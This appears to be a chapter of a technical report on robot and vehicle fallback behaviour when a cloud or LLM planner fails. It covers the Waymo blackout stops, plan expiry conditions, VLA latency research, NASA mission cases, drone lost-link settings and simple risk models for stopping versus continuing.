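On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer.

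Waymo gave regulators a timeline in a filing (Waymo, 2026). The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the answers slowed, so some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, which numbered fewer than 64.

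The 96% figure describes how the stops ended, and the stops could still have caused long delays. The filing doesn't give the length or location of each stop, and the city has no access to those details. The filing also counts some stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting in ordinary traffic. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's view of the same evening. The agency, which runs the city's streets and public transport, identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up one ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The agency believes its records miss many incidents, but acknowledges that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

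A car waiting for a remote worker is in much the same position as a robot waiting for a cloud-based LLM, although in this case the onboard software was working and the missing answer had to come from a person. Its stop was acceptable for the few seconds an answer was expected to take. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that merely pausing in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, shouldn't count as a minimal risk condition. He has been asking for the industry's definition of the term to include a minimum standard.

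Waymo responded partly by making its cars stop less. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, so the cars there send fewer requests and cross dark junctions more decisively. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually do this, although Waymo's account doesn't include the number of near misses.

In July 2026, several Waymo cars got caught in heavy traffic in San Francisco after the Fourth of July fireworks. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that their batteries apparently ran out and they stopped in the road. Waymo's staff and the fire department took several hours to clear them. The article relies on news reports and social media posts and cites no official finding, so the cause is less certain than in the December case.

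If the account is accurate, it shows what happens when nobody sets a time limit on standing still. A stationary electric car keeps powering its computers, sensors and air conditioning, and once the battery is empty, it can't move to a better place. The car should leave for a parking space while it still has enough charge to reach one, just as the hovering drone must leave for its pad. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes accepting a task only if the robot has enough power to recover safely as well as to finish.

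### When many machines stop at once

An LLM planner in the cloud may serve a whole fleet, so one outage can stop every machine in it. A safe state that works for one machine may not work for a hundred, because the machines share roads, landing pads, remote staff and recovery crews. TechNode's analysts criticized the Wuhan cars on this point, saying their "safe stop" may not have allowed for how so many stopped cars would affect traffic.

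Remote help is often the first thing to run short. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 machines are waiting, and the newest will wait ten minutes for an answer. A waiting machine sends no new requests, so the queue can't grow forever, but by the time it levels off, much of the fleet may be stopped in the road.

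Emergency workers who could clear the road can also get stuck in a queue. During the blackout, San Francisco's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo and city officials later agreed at a public hearing that companies rely too heavily on first responders to move stopped cars.

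Stopped machines can also trap each other. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in images from the blackout, and he points out that the operator may have to free particular cars first. Software that treats each car as independent can't work out which cars to free first. A central system could, but it has to keep running when the planner is offline, so it should not share the planner's server or network.

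A fleet takes time to clear the road after being ordered to. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. It now alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. A fleet with an LLM planner could use a similar alert for missed planner deadlines and start moving machines off busy routes before the planner goes fully offline.

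The designer can estimate in advance how many machines a safe state can serve. For example, several inspection drones might lose the same planner and arrive together at the same prepared pad. Each can hover for seven minutes after it arrives, and a ground crew needs three minutes to remove a landed drone. The first drone lands at once, the second after three minutes and the third after six. The fourth would have to wait nine minutes, two minutes longer than it can hover. The pad passes all four tests for a single drone, but if more than three might arrive together, the operator needs another pad or a smaller fleet.

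## How long an approved plan stays valid without its planner

A drone that flies on to a prepared pad and a car that drives on to the next exit are both still following their old plans, so the designer has to know how long a plan stays valid once the planner can no longer revise it. It may be a third of a second for a robot arm picking bricks off a turntable, or nine days for a spacecraft flying past Pluto.

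### What an approval covers

An approval applies only to the conditions that the checker examined. For the inspection drone in the whole-route setting, these are its own starting condition, the map, the people and machines nearby, the battery, and the period for which all of this should hold. The drone can test part of each assumption in flight:

| Part of the approval | What the checker assumed | What the drone can test | What it can't test |
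|---|---|---|---|
| Start state | It leaves the pad on time with its usual camera | Position, speed, delay, motor effort | Damage that doesn't yet affect the flight |
| Map | Nobody has built anything in the corridor since the survey | Solid obstacles within sensor range | Obstacles round a corner |
| Other agents | People and cranes stay out of the corridor | Movement within sensor range | What people are about to do |
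| Resources | The battery will last, with a reserve | Charge, wind and rate of use | A cell that is about to fail |
| Period | The site stays closed to the public until 14:00 | The time | An early reopening |

The start state matters throughout the flight. If a gust pushes the drone 10 m off its route, it may be in airspace that the checker never examined, even if the map and battery are as expected. Lateness has a similar effect, because a route that crosses a crane's path may be clear at 13:50 and blocked five minutes later.

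A machine can also finish a plan after one of the plan's assumptions has failed. Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed reports from about 450 dives by Sentry, an underwater research vehicle with no LLM planner. On one dive, a methane sensor mounted on the outside of the vehicle caused uneven drag at speeds above 0.6 m/s. Sentry completed the survey at every planned altitude but strayed well away from its planned lines. A monitor that compared its actual track with the planned one could have detected this, and slowing down would probably have fixed it. The operators limited later surveys to 0.6 m/s.

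Thierauf and Scheutz have a separate category for faults that wear a system down without changing its behaviour during the dive. An execution monitor that watches only behaviour would miss them.

### Writing an expiry that software can test

An approved plan should expire based on both a time limit and a list of conditions. The conditions cover the assumptions that the machine can test itself, and the time limit covers the rest.

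The designer can often calculate the time limit from how fast conditions could change. Suppose that site cameras show nobody within 50 m of the drone's remaining route just before the planner goes offline. If the drone must stay 5 m away from people, and people on the site walk at 1.5 m/s, nobody can get too close for (50 − 5)/1.5 = 30 seconds. That is long enough to reach the prepared pad, which is 20 seconds away, but not the home pad, which is 60 seconds away. If somebody might run at 5 m/s, the limit falls to 9 seconds, and a person could get too close before the drone reaches either pad.

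The drone could continue beyond this 30-second limit if it had a sensor that reliably detected people 26 m ahead and nothing hid them from view. If the drone is flying at 8 m/s and takes a second to detect a person and react, it travels 8 m in that second and another 8 m during two seconds of braking. A person walking towards it covers 4.5 m in those three seconds, and the drone must still be 5 m away when it stops.

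The expiry for this flight might then read as follows. The plan expires 30 seconds after the last camera report, unless the drone's own person detector is working, or as soon as any of these is true:

- The drone is more than 3 m off its route or 5 seconds behind schedule.
- The charge is only just enough to reach the nearest pad with the reserve intact.
- The sensors detect a person or an obstacle within 26 m on the path ahead.
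- The drone loses its position fix.
- The execution monitor stops working.

The last condition is easy to forget, because the drone may fly perfectly well without its monitor.

NASA's New Horizons spacecraft, which flew past Pluto in July 2015, stored predictions of its own path that were each valid for a fixed period, according to Rogers and Flanigan in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*. If the precise prediction expired, the software switched to a coarser one and put the spacecraft into a safe state, pointing at Earth, until engineers sent new data. If every prediction expired, the spacecraft could still find the Sun with a sensor and point an antenna well enough to receive commands.

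*The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) describes another rule. At the end of each command sequence, the software checked whether the next one was in memory. If it wasn't, the spacecraft went into the safe state. The planners were people on Earth, but an onboard computer could apply the same rule when an LLM planner stops sending plans.

Timers and sensor thresholds can't interpret an unexpected scene. Someone waving both arms 40 m from the route may be greeting the drone or warning it about a gas leak. In both cases, the monitor detects a person at a safe distance and lets the drone continue. An LLM planner with a camera feed might have recognised the warning, so losing the planner also removes possible help with scenes the rules don't cover.

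The designer can make the plan expire whenever the camera shows something the software can't classify. The drone would then stop for the warning, but it might also stop for a new billboard or a flock of birds. Unnecessary stops are more acceptable for a drone that can hover safely than for a car on a motorway. The person or program that approves the plan should set the expiry, because a planner that has misjudged the scene may also misjudge how long its plan will stay safe.

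### Measuring the effect of late plans

Researchers have measured the effects of late plans most closely in robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models* (VLAs). These models turn camera images and an instruction into a short sequence of small movements. They control the motors more directly than the other planners discussed so far, and their plans last about a second or less.

Three quantities describe the timing, all counted in steps of the robot's controller:

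- The *prediction horizon*, H, is the number of steps in each sequence the model produces.
- The *execution horizon*, s, is the number of those steps the robot carries out before it moves on to a new sequence.
- The *delay*, d, is the number of steps between the camera image and the arrival of the sequence based on it.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the condition for a robot that keeps moving while the model works:

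d ≤ s ≤ H − d

The execution horizon is the number of steps the robot carries out from one sequence before switching to the next. It must be at least as long as the delay, so that the model has time to finish one sequence before it starts the next. It must also be no longer than the full sequence length, H, minus the delay, so that the robot has enough old steps to carry out while it waits. In tests on real robot arms, H was 50 steps of 20 milliseconds, or one second in total, and the normal delay was about 6 steps, so the execution horizon could be anything from 6 to 44 steps. A delay of 16 steps narrows the range to between 16 and 34, and if the delay is more than 25 steps, or half a second, no execution horizon meets both limits.

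These numbers also determine how quickly the planner must respond. A robot that requests a new sequence after 25 steps has 25 left to run, so the new sequence must arrive within half a second. The inspection drone has the same kind of deadline in the short-leg setting, but it is measured in seconds.

A late sequence may also fail to fit the movement already under way. Suppose the old sequence takes the arm over an obstacle and the new one underneath. An abrupt switch would jerk the arm, and an average of the two might send it straight at the obstacle. Black and colleagues' method, *real-time chunking*, fixes the first d steps of the new sequence to match what the robot will already have done by the time the new sequence arrives. Later steps can gradually move away from the old sequence.

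They compared real-time chunking with pausing and with averaging on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle and folding shirts. The comparison took 480 trials and 28 hours of robot time. They also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to imitate a larger model or a distant server. Real-time chunking worked as quickly and as well as it did without the added delay. Robots that paused for each new sequence got steadily slower as the delay grew. With averaging, either added delay made the arms shake so much that they triggered their protective stop.

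Pausing also seemed to cause mistakes. The robots that paused took longer to complete their tasks, even after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the total time. They point out that stopping between sequences changes how the robot moves, so the model encounters situations that weren't in its training data.

Even so, these arms could hold their position whenever they ran out of steps. Holding still was not possible in the accompanying simulations of throwing, catching and balancing. In all these experiments, new sequences arrived late but were never missing. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, a new sequence still arrived after about 16 steps, well before the old one ran out.

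### When the robot runs out of steps

In *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving*, Bansal, He and colleagues (2026) studied robots that run out of actions. They call this *starvation* and measure it as the share of controller steps for which a robot has no action. In their study, ten robot arms shared one model on a remote server. Some sorted bricks from a fixed position into bins, while others picked moving bricks off a turntable.

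The same model's plans stayed valid for different lengths of time in the two tasks. The researchers let a bin-sorting robot use up to 20 steps of each sequence, or two-thirds of a second. They let the turntable robots use only 10, because a moving brick soon leaves the place where the camera saw it.

Starvation also reduced output more at the turntable than in bin sorting. In one test, a single turntable robot shared the server with nine bin-sorting robots. When the server gave the turntable robot priority, it starved for 13% of the time and sorted 8.3 bricks a minute. When the server instead prioritized whichever robots would run out soonest, the turntable robot starved for 43% of the time and sorted 3.7 bricks a minute, a loss of 56%. In another test, with five robots on each task, starvation among the bin-sorting robots rose from 8% to 46%, but their output fell by only 31%.

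These figures are rough because each setting had only three one-minute runs, and the turntable comparison is between 25 bricks and 11. In some settings, starvation and output rose together, which Bansal and colleagues attribute partly to noise and partly to abrupt switches between sequences. But their simulations show the same general pattern, in which moving objects make robots more sensitive to both old and missing plans.

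In simulations of poor networks, random variation around a typical delay of 50 milliseconds each way made almost no difference, because the robots had steps in reserve. Raising the typical delay from 25 to 500 milliseconds steadily reduced output with every scheduling method tested. A stored plan can therefore make up for an occasional late answer, but not for a planner that is always slow.

When a robot pauses to wait for its planner, it stops counting steps, but the objects around it keep moving. If its limit is 10 steps and it pauses after 6, it can still take the other 4 when it resumes, however old they are. The software should therefore measure a plan's age in elapsed time, starting when the camera took the image. If it starts counting when the plan arrives, a slow planner's plans will appear newer than they are.

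Some VLAs write their movements as text-like codes that the robot's software occasionally can't decode. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* that when decoding fails, the widely used model π0-FAST substitutes movements calculated from the statistics of its training data. The robot keeps moving, but its movements no longer come from a plan for the scene in front of it. Lee and colleagues avoid this by restricting the model to codes that it can finish in time and the software can decode. A designer who can't do that should let the previous plan run only until it expires.

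### Instructions that outlast their details

A plan's goal can stay valid longer than its exact movements. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called CloudEdgeVLA. A large model in the cloud turns the instruction and a camera image into a summary of the task. A small model on the robot combines the latest summary with a current image to choose the movements. The researchers trained the system on old and new images with the same correct action, so that it learned to cope with outdated summaries.

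In simulation, with random delays of up to 40 steps, twice the longest delay in its training, the method succeeded in 64% to 78% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. Without delay, it succeeded in 92% to 98%. The best of the other methods succeeded in at most 6.4% of trials with delays. Removing the current image cut the method's success rate from 94% to 81% on one set of tasks with delays of up to 10 steps.

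A small test on a real arm gave similar results. The arm had to put a toy bear in a box despite one second of extra network delay. CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, and in 7 of 10 when the researchers moved the target by up to 10 cm while the arm was reaching. The comparison method, which predicts where the robot will be when the answer arrives, failed every time.

This is encouraging for designers who want a robot to continue through short interruptions, but Peng and colleagues didn't test a complete loss of the cloud model. In their experiments, new summaries still arrived, but late. They acknowledge that a long disconnection could invalidate even the summary of the task, and that a real robot would still need timestamps and a local fallback policy.

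The timestamps are essential because the small model has no information about how old its summary is. It uses the last one that arrived and doesn't wait for another. If the cloud model went offline permanently, nothing in this design would stop the robot from acting on the same summary indefinitely. A system that tolerates delay well may therefore need a separate expiry timer more than a system that visibly stalls does.

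### Driving on Mars without the model

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover followed routes that a language model had planned, without further help from it. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had used Anthropic's Claude to choose the waypoints from orbital images and terrain slope data. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports drives of 210 m on 8 December and 246 m on 10 December.

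The plan went through two checks on Earth. JPL ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Engineers also reviewed the route, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Ground-level images that Claude hadn't seen gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they adjusted the route there. They made only minor changes elsewhere.

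On Mars, the rover's AutoNav software could steer around obstacles between waypoints. Claude could not have helped even if it had stayed connected, because a signal took about 20 minutes to reach the rover. The second drive averaged about 100 m an hour over two and a half hours. At that speed, the rover would have covered about 65 m between sending an image to Earth and receiving an answer.

The rover could reasonably finish these plans without the planner because rocks and slopes hardly change within a few hours, and no other vehicles or people were nearby. It could also handle small map errors itself, and if it met a larger problem, it could usually stop and wait for instructions. An inspection drone on a busy site has few of these advantages, even if its plan passes equally thorough checks.

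The soil was the least certain part of the plan. Images show where sand is but don't reliably show how far a wheel will sink into it. Anthropic's account mentions the Spirit rover, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. Stopping doesn't free a rover that is already stuck, so the monitor has to detect slipping wheels early. The two successful drives show the process can work, but they are too few to show how often a route planned this way would lead into such a trap.

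### Why New Horizons kept going

Unlike Perseverance, New Horizons could not stop if its plan failed, because it would pass Pluto on 14 July 2015 whatever its computers did. Its designers therefore changed the fault rules for the flyby.

During the cruise to Pluto, a serious fault would make the software suspend the command sequence and put the spacecraft into a safe state. From seven days before closest approach until two days after it, the spacecraft was in what the team called Encounter State. Rogers and Flanigan explain that in this state the software would respond to faults, even a processor reset or a failed guidance sensor, without suspending the sequence, so that the spacecraft could still make as many observations as possible.

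An accident ten days before the flyby shows how a fault would have interrupted observations under the ordinary rules. On 4 July, the main computer overloaded while compressing data and writing the flyby commands to its memory at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer and, because it wasn't yet in Encounter State, entered safe mode. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that observations stopped until 7 July, partly because the mission's leaders chose to focus on recovery. The team lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, none of them essential.

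A pause of the same length starting on 13 July would have lasted through the closest approach. In Encounter State, the computer would have restarted and rejoined the sequence in about seven minutes, according to the project manager. The team had planned repeats of every essential observation, spaced so that one restart couldn't ruin them all.

The approved plan had caused the accident. NASA found a hard-to-detect timing flaw in the command sequence, and no hardware or software fault. Continuing a plan that has caused a fault might cause the same fault again, but the team could rule that out here because the flyby sequence didn't include another operation of the same kind.

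The team also made the sequence less dependent on exact predictions. They could shift all its commands earlier or later by changing one number, and could send updates until two days before closest approach. The observations of the small moons covered a wide enough area to succeed without the latest position updates. If the team had found dangerous debris near Pluto, they could have loaded another sequence that turned the main antenna forward as a shield.

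In 2012 the team rehearsed the busiest 22 hours of the flyby on the spacecraft itself, and in 2013 they rehearsed most of the nine-day sequence. In the first rehearsal they found pointing errors that built up during fast turns. In the second, the daily updates exhausted the staff. The team kept safe mode available both times to protect the spacecraft, so neither rehearsal tested in flight how the spacecraft would continue through a serious fault.

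New Horizons completed the flyby successfully. The case for continuing was unusually strong because stopping would have defeated the mission's main purpose without making the spacecraft much safer, and there were no people nearby to endanger. Designers need stronger evidence before they let an LLM-planned machine that works among people ignore faults in this way.

### Lost-link settings on drones

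Drone autopilots have settings that determine whether a drone stops or continues when it loses contact with the ground station. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, applies the operator's chosen response when its data link timer runs out. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists the options as disabled, hold, return, land, disarm and terminate. If the response is disabled, a drone on a mission continues the mission.

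ArduPilot, the other major open-source autopilot, offers a similar choice. If it loses contact with the ground station, it can land the drone, fly it home directly or retrace its earlier path. A separate option lets it continue an automatic mission.

Each response relies on a different part of the approval. For the inspection drone in the whole-route setting, they compare as follows:

| Response | What must still be true | How it can fail |
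|---|---|---|
| Continue | The rest of the route is clear and the battery will last | The site has changed since the check |
| Hold | The drone has a position fix and enough charge | The link doesn't return before the battery runs low |
| Return | Someone has checked the way home | A straight line home crosses a building or crane |
| Land | The ground below is clear | The drone is over water, a road or people |

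A drone that abandons its plan and flies home is following another plan, which someone also has to approve. If the checker examined only the inspection route, a straight flight home may cross unchecked airspace. Retracing the outward path avoids the fixed obstacles the drone has already passed, but a crane may have moved since then.

PX4 lets an operator set the autopilot to ignore loss of the pilot's radio control while the drone is following a mission, and an older version of its documentation lists this as the default. This is reasonable when the whole mission is on board and the pilot's radio is only a backup, but less so when the drone receives one short leg at a time, because it will soon have nothing left to follow.

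According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most current PX4 failsafes first make the drone hold for a set number of seconds so that the user can notice the problem and override the response. With an LLM planner, there may be no user watching. The hold begins only after the link timer has run out, and in the short-leg setting a 10-second timer would be too long.

Holding can prolong an outage. If a building is blocking the radio signal, a drone that hovers behind it may never reconnect. Thierauf and Scheutz suggest that when an underwater vehicle briefly loses contact with its ship, it can wait or keep moving to leave the area where the signal failed. The drone could also keep moving if its approved route leads back into coverage and the plan hasn't expired. But if the cloud model has crashed, moving won't help, and the link timer won't run out while the ground station is still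 connected.

A lost-link response can also fail to start. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have returned to base automatically, but it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software fault. The Fire Scout had no LLM planner, but a drone with one could fail the same way. An execution monitor should therefore check that the drone has started its fallback, and have another response ready if it hasn't.

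## Comparing the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing

An operator who chooses a drone's lost-link setting has to predict which response will be safest. Control engineers have analysed this problem on a smaller scale, by studying what a machine should do when a single control message fails to arrive.

### Zeroing the input or holding the last one

Schenato (2009), in *To Zero or to Hold Control Inputs With Lossy Links?*, compared the two simplest responses. A remote controller reads the machine's state x at each step k (its distance from a target, for example) and sends an input u over a link that sometimes loses messages. The state then changes as follows:

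x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

A describes how the state changes without any input, and B describes how strongly it responds to the input. The controller always requests L x(k), where L is a fixed number called the gain. If ν(k) is 1 when the message arrives and 0 when the link loses it, the two strategies are:

- Zero the input: u(k) = ν(k) L x(k)
- Hold the last input: u(k) = ν(k) L x(k) + (1 − ν(k)) u(k−1)

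The better strategy depends on how often the link loses messages and on how heavily the designer penalises large inputs compared with errors in the state.

Schenato's numerical examples use A = 1.2 and B = 1, so the state grows by 20% at every step without input. Either strategy can keep this machine stable only if the link loses fewer than 1/A², or 69.4%, of the messages. If the link loses half of them and large inputs carry no penalty, the best gain for zeroing is −1.2, which brings the state to zero as soon as one message arrives. The best gain for holding is only −0.375, because the machine may repeat each input several times, and repeating a strong one would overshoot. If the state starts at 1, his formulas give an expected total squared error of 3.6 for zeroing and 8.2 for holding.

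If there is no penalty for large inputs, setting the input to zero when a message is lost works better than repeating the last input, at every loss rate the machine can tolerate. If large inputs are penalized, the best inputs are small and change slowly, so the last one is still nearly right a step later, and repeating it works better when losses are rare. Near 69.4%, the highest loss rate the machine can tolerate, setting the input to zero works better again, because the link often loses several messages in a row and the repeated input overshoots.

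A simpler machine shows both effects. Let x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), so the machine stays put without input. It starts at 1, and its target is 0. If the controller uses u = −x, the first message brings the state to 0. If the link then loses the next message, zeroing the input leaves the state at 0, but holding the last input applies −1 again and moves the state to −1, as far from the target as it started.

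If the controller uses u = −0.2x, the first message brings the state only to 0.8. Holding then repeats an input of −0.2, which at first moves the state closer to the target. A controller can also send a list of predicted future inputs with every message, an option that Schenato mentions but doesn't analyse. The table compares all three after an outage that begins at 0.8:

| Lost steps | Zero the input | Hold the last input | Follow a stored list |
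|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.11 |

After eight lost steps, holding and zeroing leave the machine equally far from the target. Beyond eight, holding is worse and keeps getting worse as long as the outage lasts.

An approved plan is more like a stored list of commands than a held input, because it contains later steps and an end. *Design of a Networked Controller for a Two-Wheeled Inverted Pendulum Robot* (2018) describes a balancing robot that works from such a list and stayed upright when the link lost three control messages. A drone that only repeats its last velocity command has no later steps to follow, and nobody has approved where it will end up.

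These results apply only partly to a planner outage. Schenato assumed that each message has the same independent chance of getting lost, while an outage stops every message until it ends. Li, Li and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Control for Discrete-time NCSs with Input Delay and Markovian Packet Losses*, studied losses that depend on whether the previous message arrived. They call holding harder to compute but "much better in most cases", especially while the machine is still settling. But their model also assumes that messages resume. *Robust performance for switched systems with constrained switching* (2024) notes that if a machine is unstable without control and nothing more is known about the losses, no controller can guarantee stability. Such a machine therefore needs some onboard control that keeps working during the outage.

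*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) treats zeroing an actuator's input and holding its last value as alternatives. Zeroing the input isn't the same as moving to a safe state, since a drone whose motors receive zero input falls. Continuing the approved plan works best when the situation changes slowly and the planner is offline only briefly.

### A simple risk model

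To compare whole policies, a designer can add up the chance of an accident under each one. Assume for now that all accidents are equally harmful. If the machine continues for T seconds:

risk of continuing = λT + aT²/2 + risk at the end

λ is the chance of an accident per second just after the planner goes offline, and a is the rate at which that chance rises as the plan gets older (not the braking deceleration, as in the earlier calculations). After t seconds the chance per second is λ + at, and adding this up over T seconds gives the first two terms. The last term covers the landing or stop at the end of the plan.

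If the machine stops and waits D seconds for the planner or a recovery crew:

risk of stopping = risk of the manoeuvre + waiting hazard × D

The waiting hazard is the chance of an accident per second in the safe state. Adding such probabilities is accurate as long as they are small.

The following figures for the inspection drone in the whole-route setting are illustrative. Let λ be 0.00001 per second and a be 0.0000002 per second squared. Landing on a prepared pad carries a risk of 0.0001, and landing at once on whatever is below carries a risk of 0.0002. The waiting hazard is 0.000001 per second on unprepared ground, where a vehicle might hit the drone, and negligible on the pad.

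| Response | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fly 60 seconds to the home pad | 0.0006 + 0.00036 + 0.0001 | 0.00106 |
| Land at once and wait 300 seconds | 0.0002 + 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Land at once and wait 1,800 seconds | 0.0002 + 0.0018 | 0.002 |
| Fly 20 seconds to the prepared pad | 0.0002 + 0.00004 + 0.0001 | 0.00034 |

Landing at once is safer than flying home if the wait is shorter than (0.00106 − 0.0002)/0.000001 = 860 seconds, a little over 14 minutes. Landing at the prepared pad is always safer than flying home, and it is safer than landing at once if the wait is longer than 140 seconds.

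The same formula gives the longest flight to a prepared pad that is still worth making. If the alternative is a five-minute wait on unprepared ground, the pad can be up to about 31 seconds away. For a half-hour wait, the limit is about 97 seconds. A designer could use figures like these to decide how far apart to place the pads.

The remaining distance also matters. In the last 9 seconds before the home pad, continuing is safer than landing at once, however short the wait would be. Reliability engineers have reached a similar conclusion about mission abort, the decision to give up a task to save the machine. In the models reviewed in *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies* (Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2023), trouble early in a mission usually favours aborting, while trouble near the end favours continuing. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect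 Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) proves that a mission can have a point after which continuing is always best, even if the machine shows signs of a defect.

In the short-leg setting, where both policies end in a hover, flying for the full 6.5 seconds before braking adds a risk of only about 0.00007.

This comparison depends on how dangerous it is to fly without the planner. A λ of 0.00001 per second means one accident in about 28 hours of flight. Sun and colleagues cite an average of 4.5 accidents per 100,000 flying hours for American helicopter ambulances, a rate about 800 times lower. The drone's rate should be high because it assumes a busy site with nobody revising the plan, but a designer might easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If λ and a were both 100 times smaller, flying home would carry a risk of 0.00011 and be safer than landing at once, however long the wait.

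*Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) describes software that makes this kind of comparison for emergency landings. It produces two landing plans by different methods, estimates the risk of each in the air and on the ground, and selects the plan with the lower risk, even if the difference is slight. Both plans are landings, so the software doesn't address whether to land at all. The paper's own comparison of the two methods, however, counts a difference as significant only above a set threshold. A threshold like this is worth copying, since a gap of a few per cent between two policies is much smaller than the likely error in λ.

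### Accidents that do unequal harm

A drone that crashes in flight may hit a person, which is worse than losing only the drone when a truck crushes it on the ground. If an accident in flight or during landing does ten times as much harm as one during the wait, the weighted risk is 0.0106 for flying home and 0.002 plus the waiting risk for landing at once. The break-even wait rises from 860 to 8,600 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours.

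Stopping can also be riskier than continuing. If the drone is over a crowded yard, an immediate landing may be the only part of either policy that endangers anyone. Weighting that landing's risk tenfold gives 0.002 before adding any risk from the wait, so flying home is better however long the wait lasts, and the prepared pad is better still.

Some published methods don't yet distinguish the probability of a failure from the harm it would cause. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024) tests programs that decide whether an aircraft should reroute or continue. Its rule-based program uses the probability of losing control on each route, so it would count a loss of control over an empty field the same as one over a school. The researchers leave the probability of casualties to future work.

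The model above also gives no value to finishing the job. Sun and colleagues include it by assigning one cost to losing the machine, Cs, and another to failing the mission, Cm:

cost of aborting = Cm + Cs × chance of losing the machine on the way to safety

cost of continuing to the end = (Cm + Cs) × chance of losing the machine before it is home

Aborting makes mission failure certain. Suppose the drone needs 60 more seconds to complete the inspection, and the alternative is to land immediately and wait 300 seconds. Landing reduces the chance of an accident by 0.00056. Under these equations, landing is worthwhile only if the loss from an accident is at least about 1,800 times the loss from an unfinished inspection.

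An injury could easily pass that test, but damage to the drone alone probably wouldn't. A rule that always minimises accidents will therefore abandon many inspections to prevent damage to very few drones. Sun and colleagues also show that aborting is never the best choice if failing the mission is costly enough compared with losing the machine.

Comparing the risk of stopping with the risk of continuing gives a reliable answer only if the penalties for bad outcomes are set well. In *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management* (2023), a simulated aircraft can land immediately, change heading or continue its flight plan. The paper sets penalties for running out of energy, losing navigation and landing away from the destination, and the software learns to reduce the total penalty. If the penalty for landing away from the destination is too high, the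 software may learn to keep flying when it should land.

A designer who doesn't want to put a price on injuries could instead set a maximum risk to people and maximise the chance of completing the mission within that limit. Rodrigues and colleagues describe models that work this way, except that their limit is a minimum chance that the machine survives. If the limit on risk to people were 0.0005 per outage, for example, and every accident in the model endangered somebody, the drone could fly to the prepared pad but not home.

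### Outages of unknown length

D is unknown when the drone has to choose. Because the waiting risk is proportional to D, the designer should use the mean wait rather than the typical one. Suppose that nine outages in ten last 300 seconds and the tenth lasts two hours. The mean is 990 seconds, so landing at once carries an average risk of 0.00119, slightly more than flying home, even though landing would be safer in nine outages out of ten. Commercial model outages are similarly uneven in length.

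A recovery crew can make landing at once the safer choice, even if the outage is no shorter. If somebody always collects the drone within ten minutes, the average wait in this example falls to 330 seconds and the risk of landing at once falls to 0.00053, half that of flying home. For a drone on unprepared ground, quick collection may be easier to guarantee than a reliable planner.

The drone can also avoid having to guess how long the outage will last by going somewhere where waiting adds negligible risk. For the prepared pad, the risk is 0.00034 whether the outage lasts a minute or a day.

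A hover doesn't fit the formula because its risk doesn't grow steadily. It may be very safe for several minutes, until a low battery forces the drone to land. The designer should add the risk of that landing, multiplied by the chance that the planner will still be offline then. A hover is therefore a good choice for brief faults, provided the drone leaves for a pad while it can still reach one.

### A plan that may already be wrong

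So far, λ has applied to an ordinary plan from a planner that was working properly. If the planner was failing when it wrote the plan, the designer has to add the chance that the plan itself causes an accident.

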